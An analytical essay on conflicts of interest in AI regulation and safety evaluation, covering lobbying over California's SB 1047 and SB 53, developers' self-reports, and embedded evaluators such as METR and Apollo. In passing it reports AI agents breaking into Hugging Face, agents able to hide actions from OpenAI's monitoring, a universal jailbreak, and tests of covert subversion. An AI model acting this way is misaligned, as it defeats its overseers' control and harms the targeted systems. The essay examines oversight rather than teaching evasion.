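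The most common forecast was that companies would leave. In *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, a partner at a16z predicted that most start-ups would have to relocate and that open-source AI research in the United States would be "completely crushed". OpenAI expected engineers and entrepreneurs to leave, and quoted a similar warning from a letter by Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Repeating the forecast adds little support for it unless each of them had separate evidence.

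As evidence, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Apple and Meta had announced they wouldn't make AI models available on their devices and platforms in the EU because of its regulations. But according to the headline of the article it cited about Apple, the company "may delay" features because of the EU's "big tech law". That is a weaker statement about a different kind of law, and delaying a product isn't the same as moving a company. Wiener pointed to California's 2018 privacy law, which opponents had also said would drive companies away. He was defending his own bill, so he too had a reason to choose a favourable example.

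In October 2026, nine months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic were still based in San Francisco and still releasing new models. This is evidence against the claim that any state safety law would drive leading developers away. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, which had mandatory audits and far larger penalties, and almost none about start-ups, most of which neither law would have covered. A better test would compare California with other states, before and after SB 53, on how many AI companies started there, moved in and left.

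Lawmakers could also have asked for forecasts that are easier to score. A common measure is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a company gives a 90% chance that a major developer will move its headquarters out of California within two years, and none does, the company scores 0.81, while a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01. One result proves little, since unlikely things happen, but a record of twenty forecasts would show whether a company regularly exaggerates the harm from laws it dislikes.

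Forecasts of a law's effect are also hard to check, because they compare what would happen with the law and without it, and only one of those happens. Forecasts of compliance costs partly avoid this problem, since developers can measure what they spend. Andreessen Horowitz called the costs substantial but gave no figure. Developers now know what SB 53 cost them in its first months, and if they published the amounts, lawmakers could compare them with companies' estimates for the next bill.

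A concern is also more credible when critics with different stakes share it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but worried that it could harm open-source developers. All three work with open software, so they weren't neutral, but their support for the goals makes it harder to dismiss this concern as Meta's attempt to avoid regulation. They also had some reason to worry, because even the final version required the original developer to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't cause critical harm. A developer can't easily control copies that anyone can download.

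### How to read support from a regulated company

When a company supports a law that will cost it money, the support may be a statement against interest. But the law may cost its rivals more, or the company may be accepting a mild law to avoid a strict one. Let $c$ be the company's cost of complying, $g$ its gain from the burden on rivals, $L$ the extra cost of a stricter law and $p$ the amount by which supporting the mild law reduces the chance of the stricter one. Supporting the mild law is against the company's financial interest only if

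$$c>g+pL$$

Suppose complying with a bill would cost a company $10 million, the burden on its rivals would be worth $4 million to it, and a stricter law would cost it another $100 million. If supporting the bill makes the stricter law 10 percentage points less likely, the company can expect $14 million in benefits, or $4 million after compliance costs. If compliance cost $20 million, it would lose $6 million. Outsiders rarely know any of these numbers, but each reading predicts different behaviour.

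Anthropic first offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. Its objections included a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and enforcement before any harm had occurred. The legislature removed the agency and narrowed such enforcement. In its August letter, Anthropic described the result as halfway between the original bill and its own version. The amended bill still contained provisions Anthropic had tried to remove, such as the duty on cloud companies to identify certain customers.

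From this record, Anthropic does not seem to have wanted to burden start-ups. It welcomed the exemption for smaller companies, and the changes it won made the law less demanding for everyone. Andreessen Horowitz argued that complex rules would help big companies with "armies of lawyers", but Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which they would have had little reason to do if they had expected it to protect them from competition.

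Anthropic could still have gained an advantage over other large developers. It already had a safety protocol, and it complained in the letter that some companies had none and others were vague about theirs. A law requiring every large developer to have one would have been a greater burden on those companies than on Anthropic. Its support therefore went only weakly against its interest. It called the burden "feasible" for companies like itself, though the bill would also have exposed it to penalties and prevented it from quietly dropping its protocol later.

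SB 53 is a better test of whether Anthropic was trying to avoid stricter rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, before it passed, and said that the requirements would formalise practices it and other leading developers already followed. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic had called transparency essential but warned that, with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It therefore also called for stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 provides transparency and modest fines, but no such liability.

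Anthropic's support thus grew as the proposals became milder. A company trying to head off a strict law would behave this way, but so would one that sincerely preferred light regulation or wanted whatever could pass after a veto. Anthropic's response to attempts to add audits or liability to SB 53 should help distinguish these motives. It should resist them if it was trying to avoid stricter rules, and support them, even where they cost it more than its rivals, if it accepted the law as a first step.

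### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and investors have also put money into elections, often through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, which opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Meta set up its own super PACs. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

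These are announced sums. Super PACs must report the donations they receive to the Federal Election Commission, but other advocacy groups can often keep their donors private, so the filings may not show all the money on either side.

A donation costs more than a letter, so it is better evidence that the donor cares about the outcome. Anthropic's gift is also some evidence that it wasn't only trying to avoid stricter laws, since electing candidates who favour regulation makes such laws more likely. But a donor that wanted to burden its rivals would give to the same candidates. A large donation also doesn't make the donor's forecasts about a bill more accurate, and a candidate's victory can't confirm them, because voters choose candidates for many reasons.

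### Experts with companies of their own

Lawmakers who distrust companies' letters may turn to academics, some of whom also have companies. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had undisclosed ties. Stoica is one of the five. CalMatters mentioned his tie to Databricks when it quoted his forecast, but the policy article listed only his university. Another is Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who publicly opposed SB 1047 and co-founded the AI company World Labs. CalMatters mentioned her former job at Google but not World Labs.

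A note added to the article in response in October 2024 says that several authors have unlisted affiliations and that the piece reflects only their personal views. Casper and colleagues consider the note inadequate because it still doesn't name the companies. Readers can tell from it that some authors have a stake, but not which ones or what they might gain.

The other twelve authors endorsed the same argument, and Casper and colleagues identified no undisclosed ties for them, so the five authors' investments can't fully explain the argument. Newsom wrote in his veto message that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The article takes a similar position, but that doesn't show Newsom drew on it.

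For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Letters about a bill are a form of advocacy, so a study of letters alone would miss much of what these experts worried about.

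The numbers show how many experts raised each concern, not how often companies succeed or which method works best. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and experts who agree to discuss corporate influence may be more worried about it than others. Those interviewed may also have heard the same stories from each other. Their accounts are most useful for deciding which records to look for, such as records of who paid for a study or met a lawmaker before a bill was drafted.

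## Developers' reports on their own models and the evaluators who check them

Companies' letters about SB 1047 and the bill itself were public, but when a developer tests its own model for dangerous abilities, outsiders usually see only the report it chooses to publish.

The largest developers have safety frameworks that set danger thresholds. Each threshold is an ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, and the developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it. The same company writes the thresholds, picks the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It usually gains from finding that a model falls below a threshold, because it can then sell the model with fewer restrictions.

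### OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. No earlier OpenAI model had done so. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got access to the model's full abilities.

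OpenAI gave up some sales by doing this, which is evidence that a company will sometimes apply its own threshold when that is inconvenient. It may not have given up much, though, because the Critical label also advertises Astra's abilities. OpenAI would also have had trouble convincing anyone that its next model was harmless, because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

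A company can report that one of its models is dangerous and still be wrong about the models it calls safe. To check its safety findings, outsiders would have to test the models that the company placed just below the danger threshold.

Even when a developer admits that a model is dangerous, it still judges whether its own safeguards will hold. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for an earlier OpenAI model that April. A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. AISI couldn't properly test the final version, and OpenAI released it anyway. The safeguards may well have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's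 account.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Some thresholds concern how much AI speeds up AI research. If models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had made the ratings.

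It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's stake would push this number up or down, so readers can't correct for the bias. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like the idea of a model that does a quarter of its maker's research. A high figure also supports the call for slower development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same month. But it could also mean that the company faces stricter duties sooner.

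The February figure does limit how wrong the August one can be. Suppose the rating model recognises all the work that Claude really led, but also wrongly credits Claude with a share $f$ of the rest. If the true share is $p$, the index will show

$$m=p+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{m-f}{1-f}$$

In February $m$ was below 1%, so $f$ must have been below 1% too. If $f$ stayed below 1%, the true share in August was at least 25%. But if $f$ had risen to 10%, perhaps because newer models' notes attribute more of the work to the model, the true share would be only 18%. The increase is more believable if Anthropic used the same rating model and instructions throughout.

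Outside researchers could settle much of this by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings. If they rated 400 pieces, their estimate would usually be within about four percentage points of the result of rating everything. They would also have to agree on what "leading" means, because a person who sets the goal and rejects two bad attempts might reasonably say she led the work herself.

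### Two versions of one risk report

The index measures who leads the work, not its speed. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent about 11 weeks studying how fast the work was going, using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

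The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. However, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

METR collected these estimates through interviews and informal polls, so the staff may have been too enthusiastic. But the two figures don't necessarily conflict. If AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project takes $0.5+0.5/12$, or 54%, of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. A newspaper that quoted only the 12-fold speedup would therefore mislead its readers, even if it reported that figure accurately.

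METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

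If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3 and is as likely to be too high as too low, there is a 46% chance that the true factor is above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side would lower that chance, but "not yet" still sounds much more certain than the evidence allowed. The statement may have been true, but the public had no way to learn how close the estimate was to two.

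In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). People in the same organisation can read the evidence differently, which is a reason not to leave the judgement to the developer alone.

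Readers can't easily assess the argument themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

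His argument is plausible and also convenient for Anthropic. A paragraph can be both dangerous to publish and valuable to a rival, so readers can't tell from the redaction alone which concern mattered more. Someone without a stake could judge this by reading the removed passages in confidence.

### How evaluators come to depend on developers

Anthropic invited METR in and could have chosen not to. Outside evaluators generally need a developer's cooperation, which gives them reason to stay on good terms with it.

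The most obvious conflict of interest is payment. In September, Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture and pay for their work. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies. An unwelcome safety report could put that business at risk, and neither company addressed the conflict in its press release. Anthropic has said that funding for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

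METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees for its work. It relies on donations, and CNBC (2026) reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It took no money from OpenAI when two of its employees and a contractor investigated the Hugging Face attack.

AI companies give METR access to unreleased models and free computing, which NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR has acknowledged that these benefits give it a reason to keep relations with the companies "cordial".

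A small calculation shows why refusing fees doesn't remove the problem. Let $V$ be the value to an evaluator of future access, and $q$ the amount by which an unfavourable report lowers its chance of getting that access. Let $R$ be what the evaluator would lose if people discovered that it had softened a report, and $d$ the chance that they would. Softening the report pays if

$$qV>dR$$

Suppose future access to a developer's models is worth $5 million to an evaluator, and an unfavourable report makes that access 20 percentage points less likely. Reporting honestly then has an expected cost of $1 million. If being caught softening the report would cost the evaluator $20 million in donations, and the chance of being caught is 10%, softening has an expected cost of $2 million, so the evaluator does better by being honest. But if redactions hide so much evidence that the chance falls to 4%, the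 expected cost of softening is only $0.8 million, less than that of honesty. Many evaluators would report honestly even at a loss, but it is safer if honesty doesn't lose them money.

Developers can also limit what an evaluator finds by restricting access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days of access to Astra before the model's release. According to its own disclosure, it received four and reduced the scope of its work. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluation.

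Conflicts of interest that come from future jobs and friendships are harder to measure. Axios reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended, but outsiders can't know whether the couple expected the appointment before then.

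METR also shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and has disclosed that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of these companies. Few people are qualified to do these evaluations, and Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

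Permanent inspection bodies could train their own staff, who would depend less on AI companies for their careers. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* recommends creating trusted outside institutions, modeled on the TÜV, before the first disaster. The TÜV is a group of German inspection bodies that grew out of checks on steam boilers.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

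An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with almost the same access as an employee. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in his essay of 12 September 2026 as a way to verify that companies were slowing down. As Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Anthropic's evaluators would have the right to publish and access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment.

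On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord is voluntary and leaves each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

Embedding auditors in AI companies gives them access to staff but may make them less willing to criticise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also warned that auditors who have a desk in the building and go to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise the friends they make there. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

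On 18 September, a network of evaluation organisations published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

1. **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Companies should embed more than one organisation and let them publish their disagreements.
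3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with redactions only for a few reasons such as security, and speak to the company's board without a filter.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering conclusion should not lead to a lawsuit or the loss of funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees who do comparable work see, and talk to staff one-to-one.

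The first condition would allow Anthropic's payment to Accenture as long as it didn't depend on the results. The letter would rule out Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools if that work is significant. But the letter isn't binding, and neither company has said how much the promotional work is worth.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors and was finalising the contracts.

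Both accounts could be accurate. An employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission has both broken a rule and communicated with an evaluator. The disagreement would then be about whether the rule was reasonable and whether OpenAI enforced it evenly. To settle this, it would help to see the messages, the written policy and a record of how OpenAI treated employees who mishandled similar information for other reasons. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since the former employees want to clear their names and OpenAI wants to be seen as open to scrutiny.

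The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, may affect evaluations. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. His report is second-hand and he is in dispute with the company, but an employee who doesn't know exactly what her dismissed colleagues did wrong has good reason to say less to an evaluator. The retaliation clause in the Forum's letter protects evaluators but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them.

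### What the November contracts allow

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general had sued the company that week over what he called a loss of control in 80 incidents. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
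|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; a broader second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
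| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings to be published |

Apollo Research's evaluation at OpenAI has an unusually well-defined subject. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo will now test four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An evaluator can refute a claim this specific, unlike a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously.

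But the developer still helps decide which questions the evaluators ask. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI says in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and the assessors don't get access to the company's Slack messages.

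The access also falls short of what Altman promised. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to, given the public pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI describes the contracts as a first phase and plans a second assessment by Transluce, with deeper access, in early 2027. The November terms will look like a cautious start if the later contracts are broader, but the critics will have been right that OpenAI retreated if it keeps renewing short projects on agreed topics.

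### When readers can see that something is missing

In Milgrom's persuasion game, a buyer can draw conclusions from a salesman's silence only if she knows he had something to disclose. Likewise, a redaction misleads readers much less if they know about it, so an evaluator's right to mention redactions matters almost as much as the right to publish.

| Assessment in 2026 | What the evaluators may publish | May they disclose redactions? |
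|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | A broad summary of a 61-page report | No |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | A full report, minus non-public information that Anthropic removes | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Two reports, minus confidential information | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions |

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* details the earliest arrangement. METR and Redwood, both nonprofits, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. The summary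 mentioned these findings even though they were plainly unwelcome, so restrictive terms don't make an evaluation worthless. But readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed something worse.

Apollo's contract also lets it publish information from a conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company control over testimony that no document supports. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and a long list of refusals would be informative. But a refusal doesn't always mean that OpenAI is hiding something, because the claim may have been wrong.

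### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote the open letter, published a standard called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. SecureBio used this standard when it disclosed how little time it had with Astra. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The evaluators are thus writing the rules for their own independence, much as companies help to write the standards they will follow under the EU's AI Act.

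Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies the industry's ties to science, criticized the Forum and its standard, AEF-1, in two blog posts. People involved in the project responded to the first by pointing him to AEF-1. In his reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he quotes several of the standard's provisions and argues that they leave large gaps.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 says that the developer under evaluation must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Bak-Coleman objects that this still allows a competitor to control the evaluator. For example, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and would gain from a harsh report. He is right about the text he quotes. Section 2.4(3) would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shares in it, but section 2.2 wouldn't rule the arrangement out. The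 Forum's later, stricter letter says that frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. The amount was $1 million, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report that relays The Information. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI may be the more important influence. The same report says OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its last announced valuation. Goodfire's managers apparently thought they could earn more by staying independent and selling to several developers. They are less dependent on OpenAI than they would be if it owned the company, but they still want it as a customer.

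Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. Question 2.4(5) on the checklist is whether any staff on the evaluation work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time. Bak-Coleman points out that someone who left the developer last month, or who is negotiating for a job there, could truthfully answer "no". The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

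Bak-Coleman found two cases in which the AEF-1 checklist left out an evaluator's ties to a developer under review. A former OpenAI employee who had joined METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention his old job. Another person, who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic, was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR evidently told readers about them even though the checklist's employment question didn't require it to.

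The general duty to disclose in section 2.4 is broad enough to cover both cases. But evaluators decide for themselves what counts as a conflict, and people tend to think their own old jobs and friendships are harmless. A specific question with a time limit would leave less to their judgement and take one line to add.

Bak-Coleman also objects to how AEF-1 treats relatives. In his invented example, an evaluator has given his shares in a developer to his sister, who still works there, and no specific question on the checklist would reveal it. His remaining objections are that evaluators' donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, which a disclosure rule could fix, and that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. Disclosure couldn't do much about this leverage, because an evaluator would still hope to be invited back after disclosing that hope.

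His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), is mainly about donors. He maps the ties among AI companies, billionaires, charities and the Forum's twelve members. Some of the billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies paid for the groups that monitored those companies.

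Bak-Coleman says he used AI extensively to help draw the map, and he invites corrections. The map shows that the ties exist, but not how they affect evaluators' reports. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer mild reports. But many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which fear of AI catastrophe is common, and a donor with that fear might prefer alarming ones. These influences could cancel out in some reports and reinforce each other in others.

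He has a stronger point when he quotes METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. That test doesn't depend on whether a donor ever interfered. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives already consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. METR may therefore have trouble persuading them even when its work is sound.

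METR's published conclusions are some evidence of its independence. Weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market debut, METR contradicted the company on whether its models might have crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have left out the disagreement. But one disagreement doesn't prove general independence, and investors may have welcomed the news that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast.

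### Licensing the evaluators

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue will have a reason to "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom has proposed that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria. It helped to draft the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill containing such a scheme, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026.

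California moved first, in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills since August. OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, too late to affect the outcome, and said it would prefer federal requirements.

A register lists auditors publicly, and a licensing system lets the state revoke the licence of an auditor who lies. Neither necessarily gives auditors access to models or changes who pays them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen if, for example, courts treated a certificate from a lenient auditor as proof that a developer had been careful.

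Developers could also choose lenient auditors, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose ten licensed organisations differ in strictness, and a developer knows from their past reports which are more lenient. If strictness follows a normal distribution, the most lenient of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations less strict than the typical one. The same selection effect raises the best of ten scores on Chatbot Arena. The state could prevent developers from choosing lenient auditors by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

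## Remedies tested in medicine, pollution control and financial advice

Researchers have tested several remedies for conflicts of interest outside AI, including random assignment of auditors. They have also measured how much a stake in the outcome distorts results, mostly in medicine. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, hundreds of studies since the mid-1990s have compared industry-funded trials with other trials.

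### How much a sponsor's stake changes medical results

In 2017, Andreas Lundh and four co-authors pooled many of these comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They collected 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

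| Outcome | Industry rate divided by rate in other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies of a drug had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would. If 90 of every 100 independent studies drew conclusions that matched their results, only about 75 industry studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for overall conclusions. For side effects, they had only four papers, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show whether sponsors understate harm.

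Sloppy methods do not seem to explain this, because the reviewers found no difference between industry studies and others in how well they randomised patients, hid the next patient's treatment group from the people enrolling them, or kept track of patients afterwards. Industry studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment.

These standard checks show whether a trial answered its question properly, but not whether the question was fair. Suppose a company compares its painkiller with a weak dose of a rival's. Even if it randomises perfectly, blinds everyone and publishes every result, its product will look better than it should. The campaign group TranspariMED (2017) reports that the reviewers listed the framing of questions and selective reporting among the ways sponsors influence results. The standard checks found no difference in selective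 reporting either, though an assessor can easily miss a measurement that the paper omits. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that there was no validated way to detect such "subtle but systematic biases".

Some of the difference may not be bias, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. A company may pay for a large trial only after a drug has done well in small ones, while a public funder may test one that is less likely to work. The reviewers write that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but a comparison like this can't prove that sponsorship is the cause. Better drugs wouldn't explain, though, why conclusions match results less often in industry studies.

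Newer figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. Of those funded only by industry, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those jointly funded with others. Heavily cited trials are unusual, so these percentages may not hold for trials in general.

The reviewers could sort studies by sponsor because most trial reports declare who paid. A similar review in AI would need evaluation reports that state their funding in a standard way, and many cases in which a developer and an outsider tested the same model for the same thing. It would also have to examine what developers chose to test. A chatbot that stays safe in short conversations may fail in long ones, and a developer that tests only short conversations would miss that failure even if it ran the tests flawlessly.

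### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. At first the plants chose and paid their own auditors, under rules that looked strict. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification.

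*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements for the average fee.

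With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010. It changed four things:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
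4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants still under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

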